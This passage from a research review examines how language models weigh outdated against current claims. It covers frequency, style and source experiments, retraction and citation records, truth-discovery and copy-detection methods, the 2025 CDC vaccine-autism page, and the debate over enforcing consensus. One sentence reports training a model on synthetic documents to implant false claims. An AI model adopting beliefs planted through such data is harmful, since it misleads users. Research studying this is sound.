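Dates can work in the same way. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or football coach. All four models gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one in 53 to 54% of cases. In 4 to 10% of the records for which a model could produce the newer name at all, it favoured the older name when asked a plain question but the newer name when the question included a date. For these records, a prompt that began with a date produced the newer name 61 to 81% of the time.

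Those recovery rates are high partly because the team selected cases in which a date was known to help. The 4 to 10% is a better guide to how often a model has the newer fact available but needs a date to use it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that older facts have an advantage because they appeared more often in the training data, but tested this only indirectly. Office holders also differ from scientific claims, because a text about the new president usually hints at when it was written, while an article about infant feeding may not.

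### Whether training favours the correct answer at equal frequency

If two answers appear equally often, frequency matching predicts that a model will favour neither. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour the correct answer anyway. The hypothesis was that a model with limited capacity might do so because correct answers follow from a compact set of rules, whereas each random mistake has to be memorised separately.

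Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, worked out step by step in English. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of the same type.

Earlier work had usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer. This is misleading when an error can take several forms. If the wrong half of the data is divided among ten different errors, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, and the correct answer wins easily. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

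share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)].

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The results, in per cent, were:

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
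| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

Only the largest model favoured correct answers over random errors, and by a modest nine points. Under the old method of comparison, the same model would have appeared to prefer the correct answer in 87.4% of pairs. Very small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in training, and the measure counts those as false, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors.

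The correct answer had no advantage at any size when the false answers followed a coherent rule. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When 60% of the solutions in the training data followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it favoured the false solution in 90%.

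Random errors were less likely to displace the correct answer by outnumbering it. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching predicts a 20% share for the correct answer, but its share in the 86-million-parameter model was 36%. Wrong answers that differ from each other also split their probability, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even when most of the data is wrong.

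One coherent false rule, tested in a separate experiment, was an exception. It added the same fixed number to the first multiplication in a solution and left every later step correct. With solutions of matching length, models preferred the correct answer 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule keep models from preferring the correct answer.

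A further experiment used larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied how predictable the errors were. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, one of which appeared in the training text. When that wrong answer was chosen at random, the correct one received 54.5 to 56.8% of the probability. When a digit in the problem determined the error, a pattern the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7%. The correct answer was still more probable than the error in the training text. In the 474-million-parameter model, it received 65.1% of the two answers' combined probability. Its share of the total fell below 50% because the other possible errors also received some probability, which may only mean that the model had become less confident in the correct answer.

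Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after these controls contradicted them, including the claim that models filter out false rules more strongly as the rules get more complicated. The narrower claim that remains is that training gave correct answers a small advantage over errors that follow no learnable pattern, and usually no advantage over errors that do.

### From false arithmetic to superseded theories

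A superseded theory is much more like the coherent rule than the random errors. The advice to wait until age three came with a rationale, applied in the same way to every high-risk infant, and appeared in well-written articles that agreed with each other. If the result carries over, training would give the newer advice no advantage beyond its share of the text, and models would prefer the older advice wherever it was in the majority. This is an inference. Krestnikov's models are tiny by current standards and learned little besides mathematics, and the paper makes no claims about commercial models.

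There is some support from ordinary text. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with a consistent set of substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, which is about what a coin toss would give. (The false paragraphs were usually longer, so this test is less clean than the one with mathematics.)

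But more of the corpus bears on a real scientific theory than on a false rule for arithmetic. A model that reads about infant peanut allergy will also read reports of the LEAP trial and the comparison between Jewish children in Britain and Israel, both of which make the newer advice easier to predict. The older theory also had supporting literature, and if that literature is larger, consistency with other knowledge could favour the superseded advice. The arithmetic experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

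Isolated errors in official texts differ from the random errors in Krestnikov's arithmetic experiment, where the model could work out the correct answer from the problem. When the French directive said "one year" instead of "two years", the error also followed no rule, but a model can't work out from any principle how long a company must keep its records. It would need other documents that give the right period, such as the directive in another language, and it would have to connect them with the French text.

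### Style, spelling and source

Models also respond to how a claim is written. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person, five texts in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. The team trained Llama 2 7B further on these texts for five epochs, then counted how often it assigned higher probability to the facts from each style.

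When two versions of a fact appeared equally often, the one from newspaper-style texts won 63.9% of the time against novels and 60.7% against social media posts. Scientific reports had a similar advantage over both and were level with newspapers. Correctly spelled texts won 59.5% of the time against texts with spelling mistakes. Frequency matching would have produced about 50% in every case. The preference varied greatly by type of fact. Newspapers beat novels on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. Newspapers still won when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so the preference wasn't simply a matter of matching the style of the question.

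Three other models, two of them Chinese, showed the same preferences to different degrees. Within the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

Li and colleagues explain this by agreement with the majority. In ordinary training text, newspapers and scientific reports mostly agree with other documents, while novels often don't, so a model can use style as a clue to which facts are worth learning. To test this explanation, the team created two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other about some of the invented people, then varied how many neutral texts supported each group. When the support was equal, the model favoured neither group. When most of the neutral texts supported one group, the model came to prefer that group's facts even about people whom no neutral text had mentioned.

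The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the two styles had equal support, and reversed it when nine neutral texts supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers. The explanation therefore holds for fine-tuning on invented facts. The team lacked the resources to test it in pretraining and warns that it may not apply to real data.

Another version of the experiment is closer to the problem of outdated text. All the biographies came from the same fictional newspaper, and only the volume number differed, with one group below 1,000 and the other above. The model had no built-in tendency to prefer later volumes. It learned to use the numbers, but because the neutral texts supported the lower volumes, it learned to prefer what would normally be the older issues.

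For superseded claims, a preference for formal writing has the same drawback as giving extra weight to journals. It would favor the current peanut guidelines over an old forum post, but it would also favor the 2000 statement over a parent's recent, badly spelled summary of the new advice. It would not favor either of two statements in the same medical journal. A preference for agreement with the majority is more worrying, because in a field where the consensus changed recently, most documents may still state the old position. A source that adopted the new view early would then look unreliable on that topic. The experiment with invented newspapers suggests a partial remedy, since a source that is right about many other things may keep some of its advantage.

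Later work on sources has looked mainly at documents supplied in the prompt rather than learned in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about an invented person, building or event. When the tables carried a source, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the prompt included the social media user's table twice, all the models switched to that version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points.

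Repeating the text mattered more here than the number of people who agreed. When a single table named two social media users as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points. Schuster and colleagues told the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition, which helped but usually wasn't enough. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also finds that models prefer some sources to others, though the preferences are weaker in small models and depend on the task.

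A model may learn from a source even if it can recognise that the source is doubtful. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents that state false claims. The model adopted the claims, although before training it had rated many of the documents as highly artificial.

### When a current document competes with several remembered answers

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that three chat models of about 7 billion parameters were less likely to adopt an answer from a passage in the prompt when the fact had changed over time. They compared facts that had changed on Wikidata, an open database, with facts that had not. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage, which in half of the cases had a substituted answer. Llama 2 switched to the answer in the passage in 78% of cases for unchanged facts and 61% for changed ones. The figures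 were 71% and 52% for Mistral, and 61% and 45% for Qwen2. This is the opposite of what one might expect if training on several dated answers left a model unsure which to give, and therefore easy to correct with a current document in the prompt.

The team's explanation is that several competing answers are harder to displace than one. This is plausible, but their data doesn't establish it. They counted edits to a Wikidata entry as a sign that the fact had changed, though an edit may also fix a mistake. When the models answered without a passage, their answers to questions about changed facts were not consistently more varied, and Llama 2's were slightly less varied.

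In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted known facts. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to stick to the remembered answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, this was also more common for countries that the training text probably mentions often. This fits the idea that repetition makes an answer harder to override, and an outdated answer that appears in thousands of documents might resist correction in the same way. But the frequency effect disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on very large corpora may store even rare facts firmly enough that frequency stops mattering.

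The wording of the prompt often mattered more than size or frequency. Rephrasing the question changed the rate at which one model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage that elaborated on it made all 31 models more likely to accept the false answer. A retrieved medical guideline is also a fluent passage, which may be why GPT-5.5 abandoned so many correct answers when Ahmed and colleagues showed it an outdated one.

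## Deciding which claims are superseded

Developers need a list of superseded claims before they can change how often those claims appear in a corpus. Journals, standards bodies and legislators already provide part of this list by publishing records of what they have retracted, corrected or replaced. For other claims, developers have to infer from indirect signs whether specialists have abandoned them.

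### Records of retractions, corrections and new editions

Retracted papers have the most convenient record. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for publishers' articles, acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it free to download. The columns listed in Crossref's documentation, *Retraction Watch*, include the paper's title, journal and authors, the dates of publication and retraction, the reasons for the retraction, and the DOI and PubMed number of both the paper and the retraction notice (PubMed is an American index of medical research). Retraction Watch updates the file every working day.

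If a training document still carries its DOI, a program can look up the DOI directly. Otherwise, the program has to compare titles, authors and years. CRAN's *Detect Retracted References in Documents and Bibliographies* describes software that tries to match exact identifiers first, then uses approximate matching. Nearly all of Gracia's matches by title and year were correct.

The file records a missing PubMed number as a blank or a zero, so a filter that treats zero as a real number could match unrelated papers to each other. Some rows describe corrections, expressions of concern (warnings that a paper may be unreliable) or reinstatements, and a filter that treats every row as a retraction would delete papers that a journal had restored. The file also covers corrections less completely than retractions. Publishers report some retractions to Crossref themselves, and Crossref warns that its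 combined feed may list the same retraction more than once, so counting the entries could overstate the total.

The larger gap is that journals retract papers for serious faults, while most superseded claims come from papers that were sound by the standards of their time. The old peanut advice, for example, was superseded without needing a retraction. The column of reasons for retraction also matters, because journals retract some papers whose findings may be sound.

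Internet standards, known as RFCs, have a more precise record. The text of an RFC never changes after publication. Anyone can report an error by quoting the original wording and proposing a correction, and a reviewer then verifies the report, rejects it or holds it for the next revision. A program can match the report to a document by the RFC's number and the quoted wording. But reports can wait a long time for a reviewer, and they don't cover changes of design, which appear in a new RFC. The index of standards lists which older RFCs the new one updates or makes obsolete.

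An EU corrigendum gives the number of the act it corrects and states the change in the form "for X, read Y", often for only one language version. Searching for the wrong wording finds verbatim copies but not summaries, translations or national laws that repeat the mistake. Amending acts, which are a separate kind of record, change the law itself.

Medical guidelines seldom come with such pairs of wordings. A new guideline usually names the one it replaces, but a developer still has to compare two long documents to find which recommendations differ. Guan and colleagues used a language model for this. Some advice also expires without being replaced. Reports from the American Academy of Pediatrics expire automatically after five years unless the academy reaffirms, revises or retires them, so an expired report may still be correct.

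Cochrane's updated reviews keep the same review number, with a suffix for the version, and the update notes may show whether the conclusions changed. This makes a review's versions easy to find, but a newspaper article about the 2011 conclusion on antibiotics has no such number. That conclusion may also have fairly described the evidence at the time.

All these records identify something an institution published. They work well for finding official copies, but much less well for finding the paraphrases that make up most of the old text on the web.

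### Citation counts

Citation counts may not help a developer identify superseded claims that nobody has formally withdrawn. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science journals. Three large projects had repeated the papers' experiments, and a paper counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

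The citation gap didn't close after the replication failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a sample of later papers that cited the experiments that had failed to replicate, and only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure.

This result does not show that a filter should distrust famous papers. It comes from comparisons within each replication project, which matters because papers in *Nature* and *Science* get far more citations than papers in specialist journals. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that when all the projects are pooled without adjustment, highly cited papers replicate slightly better. A filter that used raw citation counts would be closer to the unadjusted case. A failed replication also casts doubt on only a single finding, which specialists may never have accepted as settled.

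The pattern is similar in clinical research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research*, checked 45 prominent studies against later evidence. Later research contradicted seven of them and found weaker effects for another seven, according to MM+M's *Study finds nearly one-third of journal research contradicted*. But the share of refuted results was not significantly different in a matched set of less-cited studies. Study design was more informative. Five of the six non-randomised studies were later contradicted or found to have weaker effects, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Six studies are too few to justify a general rule, though, and the comparison of British and Israeli children that led to the LEAP trial was not randomised either.

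Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, also read what the citing articles said. They started from two 1993 studies in which people who took vitamin E had around 40% fewer cardiovascular events. A trial of 2,002 patients seemed to confirm the benefit in 1996. In January 2000, the larger HOPE trial found no benefit, with a relative risk of 1.05, and in late 2004 an analysis combining many trials found that high doses slightly increased the risk of death.

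The team sampled articles that cited either of the 1993 studies and recorded whether each article was favourable to vitamin E. The figures are percentages of the relevant articles.

| Year of citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77.4 | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| 2005 | 50.0 | 16.1 | 33.9 |

A program that counted these articles as votes would therefore still have supported vitamin E in 2005, five years after HOPE. The sample probably overstates the support, since writers who want to defend a claim have more reason to cite the studies behind it. To allow for this, the team also sampled 2005 articles that cited HOPE, and only 41.4% of those were unfavourable. Support also persisted for two other claims. In 2006, 62.5% of articles citing an influential paper on beta-carotene and cancer were still favourable, a decade after trials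 had found harm or no benefit. For oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, the figure was 61.7% two years after the main contradicting trial.

Two details could still help a curator. Citations to the vitamin E studies fell faster than normal. By 2006 they were at 20% of their peak, while citations to all articles published in the same journal in the same year were at 55% of their 1997 level. But the steeper fall began only in 2002, and papers also lose citations when their findings become textbook knowledge. More promisingly, articles that mentioned the contradicting trial were much less likely to favour vitamin E. A program could look for documents that make a claim without mentioning the best-known evidence against it, but somebody would first have to identify that evidence.

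### Expert judgement, reviews and automatic classifiers

Experts are better at spotting weak findings than their citations suggest. Before the replications, experts in each field bet on which experiments would replicate, and the market prices predicted the results well. The prices remained informative after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy controlled for statistical power, which depends partly on the size of the original experiment, so the experts weren't just doubting small studies. The papers they doubted also tended to have more citations.

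A developer could survey specialists about the claims that appear most often in a corpus. Each question would need to name one claim, its conditions, and a date, and the developer would need a defensible way to choose the specialists. The survey would lack one advantage of the betting experiments, in which a replication eventually settled each bet.

Systematic reviews already identify some superseded claims, and in the vitamin E case they were well ahead of the citing articles in doing so. Practice guidelines also did not recommend vitamin E when Tatsioni and colleagues were writing. But reviews take time and cover only questions that somebody chose to review. A verdict of "not enough information" also doesn't identify a replacement for the old claim.

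The cheapest approach would be to ask a language model which claims are superseded. Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, tried this on claims from 597 papers about language technology, published between 2000 and 2024. They had GPT-4 extract the claims and rewrite about half so that each made sense on its own. Four open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters then sorted the rewritten claims into "Advanced", "Outdated" and "Still holds true", without seeing the publication year. The largest Qwen model labelled more claims "Advanced" and fewer "Outdated" as the papers got newer, but the smaller models often applied "Advanced" to claims from as far back as 2009.

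Maab and Yamagishi describe the larger models as more accurate, but they had no correct labels and compared the answers with publication years instead. A model could produce the same trend by matching vocabulary to its period, such as "phrase-based translation" to the 2000s, regardless of whether each claim had held up.

The categories also differ from the ones a curator needs. "Outdated" covers methods that newer ones have surpassed, but a report that an old translation method did well in a 2006 competition remains true. Nearly half of the rewritten claims were also false from the start, because Maab and Yamagishi had GPT-4 write contradictions of the papers for a separate fact-checking test. It isn't meaningful to ask whether a claim that was never true "still holds true".

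That fact-checking test did have correct labels, and its results suggest that models need reference text to do the job well. Given only a rewritten claim, Qwen 2.5 72B correctly judged whether it was true or false in 61.7% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 69.8%, where guessing would score about 50%. Both scored about 86% when they also had the paper's title, abstract, keywords and some extracted sentences. These models are fairly old, and current ones would presumably do better from memory. Even so, it seems wiser to give a model the latest guideline and ask whether a document conflicts with it than to ask whether the document sounds outdated.

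Researchers could properly test such a classifier on the medical reversals that Vladika and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues have collected. They would again need to include unchanged claims of the same age, or a classifier could score well by labeling every old claim as outdated.

### Estimating the reliability of sources and claims together

Another family of methods, truth discovery, needs no labels for individual claims. It starts from the observation that reliable sources tend to make true claims and true claims tend to come from reliable sources. Neither the reliability of the sources nor the truth of the claims is known in advance, so the method guesses one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

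Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe a simple version. Suppose that a question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. A source *s* with accuracy A_s gives the true answer with probability A_s and each false answer with probability (1 − A_s)/*n*. If no answer is favoured in advance and the sources are independent, the probability that answer *v* is true is proportional to the product, over all sources that give *v*, of

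*n*A_s / (1 − A_s).

Each source's new accuracy is the average probability of the answers it gave, and the cycle begins again.

Three invented health websites say when high-risk infants should first eat peanut. Site A gives the new advice, while sites B and C give the old advice to wait until age three. If *n* is 10 and every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, each site contributes a factor of 40. The new advice scores 40, the old advice scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, and the nine answers that no site gives score 1 each. The old advice therefore gets a 97% probability of being true, and it would also win a simple vote.

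Now suppose that the sites also answer many other questions that can be checked against other sources, and that A is right 95% of the time and B and C only half the time. A's factor rises to 190, while B's and C's fall to 10 each. The new advice, supported only by A, now scores 190 against 100 for the old advice supported by B and C, and its probability is about 64%.

Dong and colleagues, then at Google, applied a more elaborate version to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Their main improvement was to separate mistakes on a page from mistakes by the extraction software, which were far more common. They could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They then checked 100 high-scoring websites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links, was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for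 only 20 of those 85. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by the new score. The new score is clearly better than popularity for ranking sources by accuracy.

The method is less suited to superseded claims. It represents each fact as a triple, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. The 2017 peanut guidelines differ by group of infants, and a triple would lose those conditions. The method also worked best when the initial accuracy of each source came from Freebase, a public database of facts, which raised a score for ranking true facts above false ones from 0.44 to 0.69. Some of that gain may reflect overlap, since the answer key also came largely from Freebase. If Freebase gave an outdated value, a website with the current one would count as wrong.

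A recent change in consensus is the hardest case. If most sources still give the old answer, the method treats it as probably true and lowers its accuracy estimate for any source that has switched. That estimate can recover only if the source is right about enough other things, as site A was.

### Copied claims

The product formula also assumes that sources reach their answers independently, which they often don't on the web. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows the consequences with a small example in which five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Only source 1 is right about all five researchers. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with some errors.

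| Researcher | Correct employer, with the sources that gave it | Wrong answers, with the sources that gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | MSR (all five) | none |
| Stonebraker | MIT (1, 3 and 4) | Berkeley (2), MS (5) |
| Halevy | Google (1 and 2) | UW (3, 4 and 5) |
| Dewitt | MSR (1 and 2) | UWisc (3, 4 and 5) |
| Carey | UCI (1) | AT&T (2), BEA (3, 4 and 5) |

A majority vote wrongly picks former employers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, according to the career histories in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, by the same team. The outdated answers win because two sources copied the same outdated list. Weighting the sources by accuracy makes things worse, because sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority most often and so appear most reliable.

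Copy detection relies on the fact that there is one way to be right and many ways to be wrong. Two independent sources will often share a true answer, but they should rarely share the same false one. The method compares how probable the observed agreement would be if the sources were independent and if one had copied the other. Let ε be the chance that an independent answer is false, *c* the share of a copier's entries that it copies, and *n* the number of possible false answers. The odds that two sources are independent are then multiplied by

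- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + *c*ε) for each true answer they share,
- ε/(*cn* + ε − *c*ε) for each false answer they share, and
- 1/(1 − *c*) for each question on which they differ.

With the settings the team later used on real data (ε = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *n* = 100), these factors are about 0.83, 0.0025 and 5. The initial odds are four to one in favour of independence. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two questions, which raises the odds to about 58 to one. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, so one almost certainly copied the other.

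This calculation uses the correct answers, which the method doesn't have at the start, so the method repeatedly estimates in turn which sources are copies, which answers are true and how accurate each source is. Once it discounts sources 4 and 5, it gets four of the five researchers right. Carey is still a tie because the three remaining sources each give a different employer. Source 1 gradually gains weight because it is right about the other four researchers, and in the fourth round the method chooses UCI.

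The team also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often gave different authors for the same book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Voting found the correct authors for 71% of the books, accuracy weights alone for 79%, and copy detection alone for 83%. Using both raised the figure to 87%, and allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89%.

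The team acknowledges that out-of-date answers are a common kind of error, so two sites may share one because neither has updated its page. They describe a variant in which sharing a common error counts as weaker evidence of copying. This avoids false accusations of copying, but makes it harder to discount a hundred parenting sites that all took their advice from the same statement in 2000, because those sites may be right about most other things, and shared true answers provide very little evidence of copying.

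In another experiment, they simulated 25 sources and added a group that tried to make the method accept a false answer. If the group's original member was wrong about half of the other questions and the rest copied everything from it, even 1,000 of them failed. If the original was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of their entries from it, four were enough to establish one falsehood, but more than 700 were needed to establish five at once. Isolated errors are therefore the main danger, and they can spread this way without any intent to deceive. A few reputable medical sources that repeat one superseded recommendation and are otherwise accurate would give the method much the same data.

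The second 2009 paper directly tracks how sources update over time. It scores each source on coverage (how many changes it records), exactness (how seldom it makes an incorrect update) and freshness (how quickly it records a change). The team followed restaurant listings in Manhattan from January to March 2009 and identified 280 restaurants that had recently closed, of which Google Maps still listed 228. One guide, TasteSpace, scored 0.97 for exactness but only 0.30 for freshness. Its entries had been right when someone added them, but it was slow to record later changes.

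Curators want to draw that distinction, but the method requires observing each source repeatedly, and it suits directories better than journals. A restaurant guide is supposed to change when a restaurant closes, while a statement published in *Pediatrics* in 2000 stays the same even after a new article replaces it.

The combined method was also slow, largely because it has to compare pairs of sources. On the bookshop data, it took 186 seconds, while voting took 0.2 seconds. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, put the usual slowdown at 10 to 100 times and proposed faster algorithms. In the same year, the Google team still left copy detection out of its web-scale system. A developer could avoid much of this computation by running the comparison only on documents that discuss a claim already under suspicion.

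### The dispute over who decides

All of these methods still need an authority. Truth discovery worked best when it started from a trusted database, and correction records depend on the institutions that issue them. Relying on an authority works for clerical errors in a law, because the legislature decides what its own law says, but no agency can decide whether a medicine works or a vaccine is harmful.

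The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided a test of the difference on 19 November 2025, when it changed its web page on vaccines and autism. HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025) reports that the old page said research showed no link. The new page called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The old statement stayed on the page, and Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* describes a footnote that attributes this to an agreement between Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Senator Bill Cassidy.

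Specialists still rejected a link between childhood vaccines and autism. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people, and had found no link. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), a joint statement by medical and patient groups, called the supposed link an "outdated, disproven idea". Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, repeated the new wording when NPR asked for a response for *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025).

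Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but kept its statement that the claim was not evidence-based. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that in August the administration was implementing a presidential order on childhood vaccines, while Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

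Several of the methods described above would handle this badly. A program that compares successive versions of official advice would record the change as a reversal and mark the old page as superseded. Filters that favor government websites or the newest text would do the same. Searching the page for the old sentence would give the opposite result, because the sentence was still there, with a footnote. A curator who follows the current consensus among most qualified specialists would keep the old conclusion and treat the new page as evidence of what the CDC published in November 2025.

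The reason given for the change is also a poor guide to whether a claim has been superseded. No finite set of studies can rule out every small or rare harm. If a finding of no link required that, a curator would have to mark many well-tested medical findings as unsupported.

Following specialists instead of governments doesn't settle every case, because official bodies can disagree without either being wrong about the evidence. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the recommended starting age for routine breast cancer screening from 50 to 40, while England's health service continued to invite women from about 50. The two bodies serve different health systems and can weigh false alarms against early detection differently. "Screening starts at 50" was therefore superseded in the US but still current in England, so a list of superseded claims needs to record where each claim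 was superseded as well as when. Claims that specialists still dispute don't belong on the list.

The best-known argument against enforcing consensus comes from the history of stomach ulcer research. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was a major cause. Many specialists were sceptical, and an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. A filter that enforced the consensus of 1985 might have removed their early papers, and a model trained on the filtered data would have had less information to draw on when the evidence changed.

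In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own judgement is infallible, and that even a true belief becomes a dead dogma if nobody is allowed to contest it. Evans and colleagues' worry about a fixed arbiter of truth is closely related, and the many changed Cochrane verdicts give it some support. A newer problem is scale, because if several developers use the same list of superseded claims, a mistake in it will affect all their models.

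The case for following consensus anyway is that a non-specialist usually has no better option. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman says that a layperson choosing between experts who disagree can consider their track records, their interests and biases, and how many other experts agree with them. He adds that further agreement counts for more only if the other experts reached their views with some independence. Dong and colleagues make the same point about websites. By this standard, the 40 studies from seven countries matter more than the number of organisations that signed the joint statement, since organisations can sign a text without examining the evidence themselves.

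Defenders of consensus can also reply that people remember the ulcer story because it is unusual, and forget most of the dissenters who turned out to be wrong. In 1985 nobody could reliably distinguish Marshall and Warren from other people who disagreed with their profession, and trials persuaded specialists within about a decade. A model that followed the consensus throughout would have been wrong in 1985 and right by the late 1990s, while one that gave every dissenter equal weight would have been unreliable the whole time.

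This reply is persuasive about what a model should tell a patient, but it is a much weaker justification for deleting the dissenting papers. Mill objects to silencing an opinion, and a developer can avoid doing that by making the current advice the default answer while keeping the minority view in the corpus, attributed to the people who hold it. His objection applies much more strongly to removing one side of a live scientific dispute than to correcting a misprinted number in a directive.

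A company also needs to give people a reason to accept its choice of authorities. If it follows official pages, a government can change its models by editing a website, but if it overrides them, it decides for itself which specialists to trust. Doing nothing does not avoid the choice, because an uncurated corpus favours whichever answer people have copied most often. The company could at least publish its list of superseded claims, giving for each the old and new wording, the body or evidence behind the change, and the date and country to which it applies. Outsiders could then challenge individual entries, which they cannot do when the decisions are hidden inside a quality filter.

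## Dating documents and the limits of recency

A dated list of superseded claims is useful only if a developer can tell whether each document was written before or after a given change. Training corpora usually record when a page was crawled rather than when it was written, and a page can be online for decades before a crawler collects it.

### The several dates of one web page

Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* on 1 November 2026. Most of the post is text that its author had written about two years earlier but never posted. The author introduces this text with the remark "It's dated, but that's the point." It explains which conjectures about hard problems most researchers believed when it was written.

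The page displays its publication date, 1 November 2026. The authorship date, when somebody wrote the text or last revised it in substance, is about 2024 for most of the post and November 2026 for the introduction. If the blogger fixes a spelling mistake in 2028, the page will have a revision date of 2028, although its argument will be no newer. Each crawler visit adds another crawl date. The evidence has a date too, because the older text is based only on what researchers had tried by 2024.

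A program that dated the whole page to November 2026 would treat two-year-old beliefs as current. Human readers can tell from the introduction that these beliefs are old, but another site could copy the old text without the introduction.

The date of the evidence matters most for superseded claims, and it is also the hardest to find. A parenting article written in 2024 that relies on the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2000 statement is using evidence that is 24 years old. In research papers, the gap between evidence and publication can sometimes be measured. For evaluations of language models, *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) calculates it as the number of days between a model's release and the publication of the paper that tests it. It uses the date a paper first appeared online where possible, because some journals assign articles to issues with a future date.

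### How software finds a date

*htmldate* (Barbaresi, 2020) looks for a web page's date in the page itself, because neither the page's address nor the server's response reliably shows when it was written or changed. The program starts with the header, where many publishing systems store a machine-readable date, and then looks for elements in the rest of the code that mark times. If both fail, it searches the text for anything that looks like a date. A fast mode accepts only precise patterns, while an extensive mode collects every candidate and picks the most plausible. The user can ask for the original date or the date of the last update.

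*Evaluation*, in htmldate's documentation, gives results from June 2026 for several such programs on 1,000 web pages. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Program | Right date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
| articleDateExtractor | 656 | 119 | 225 |
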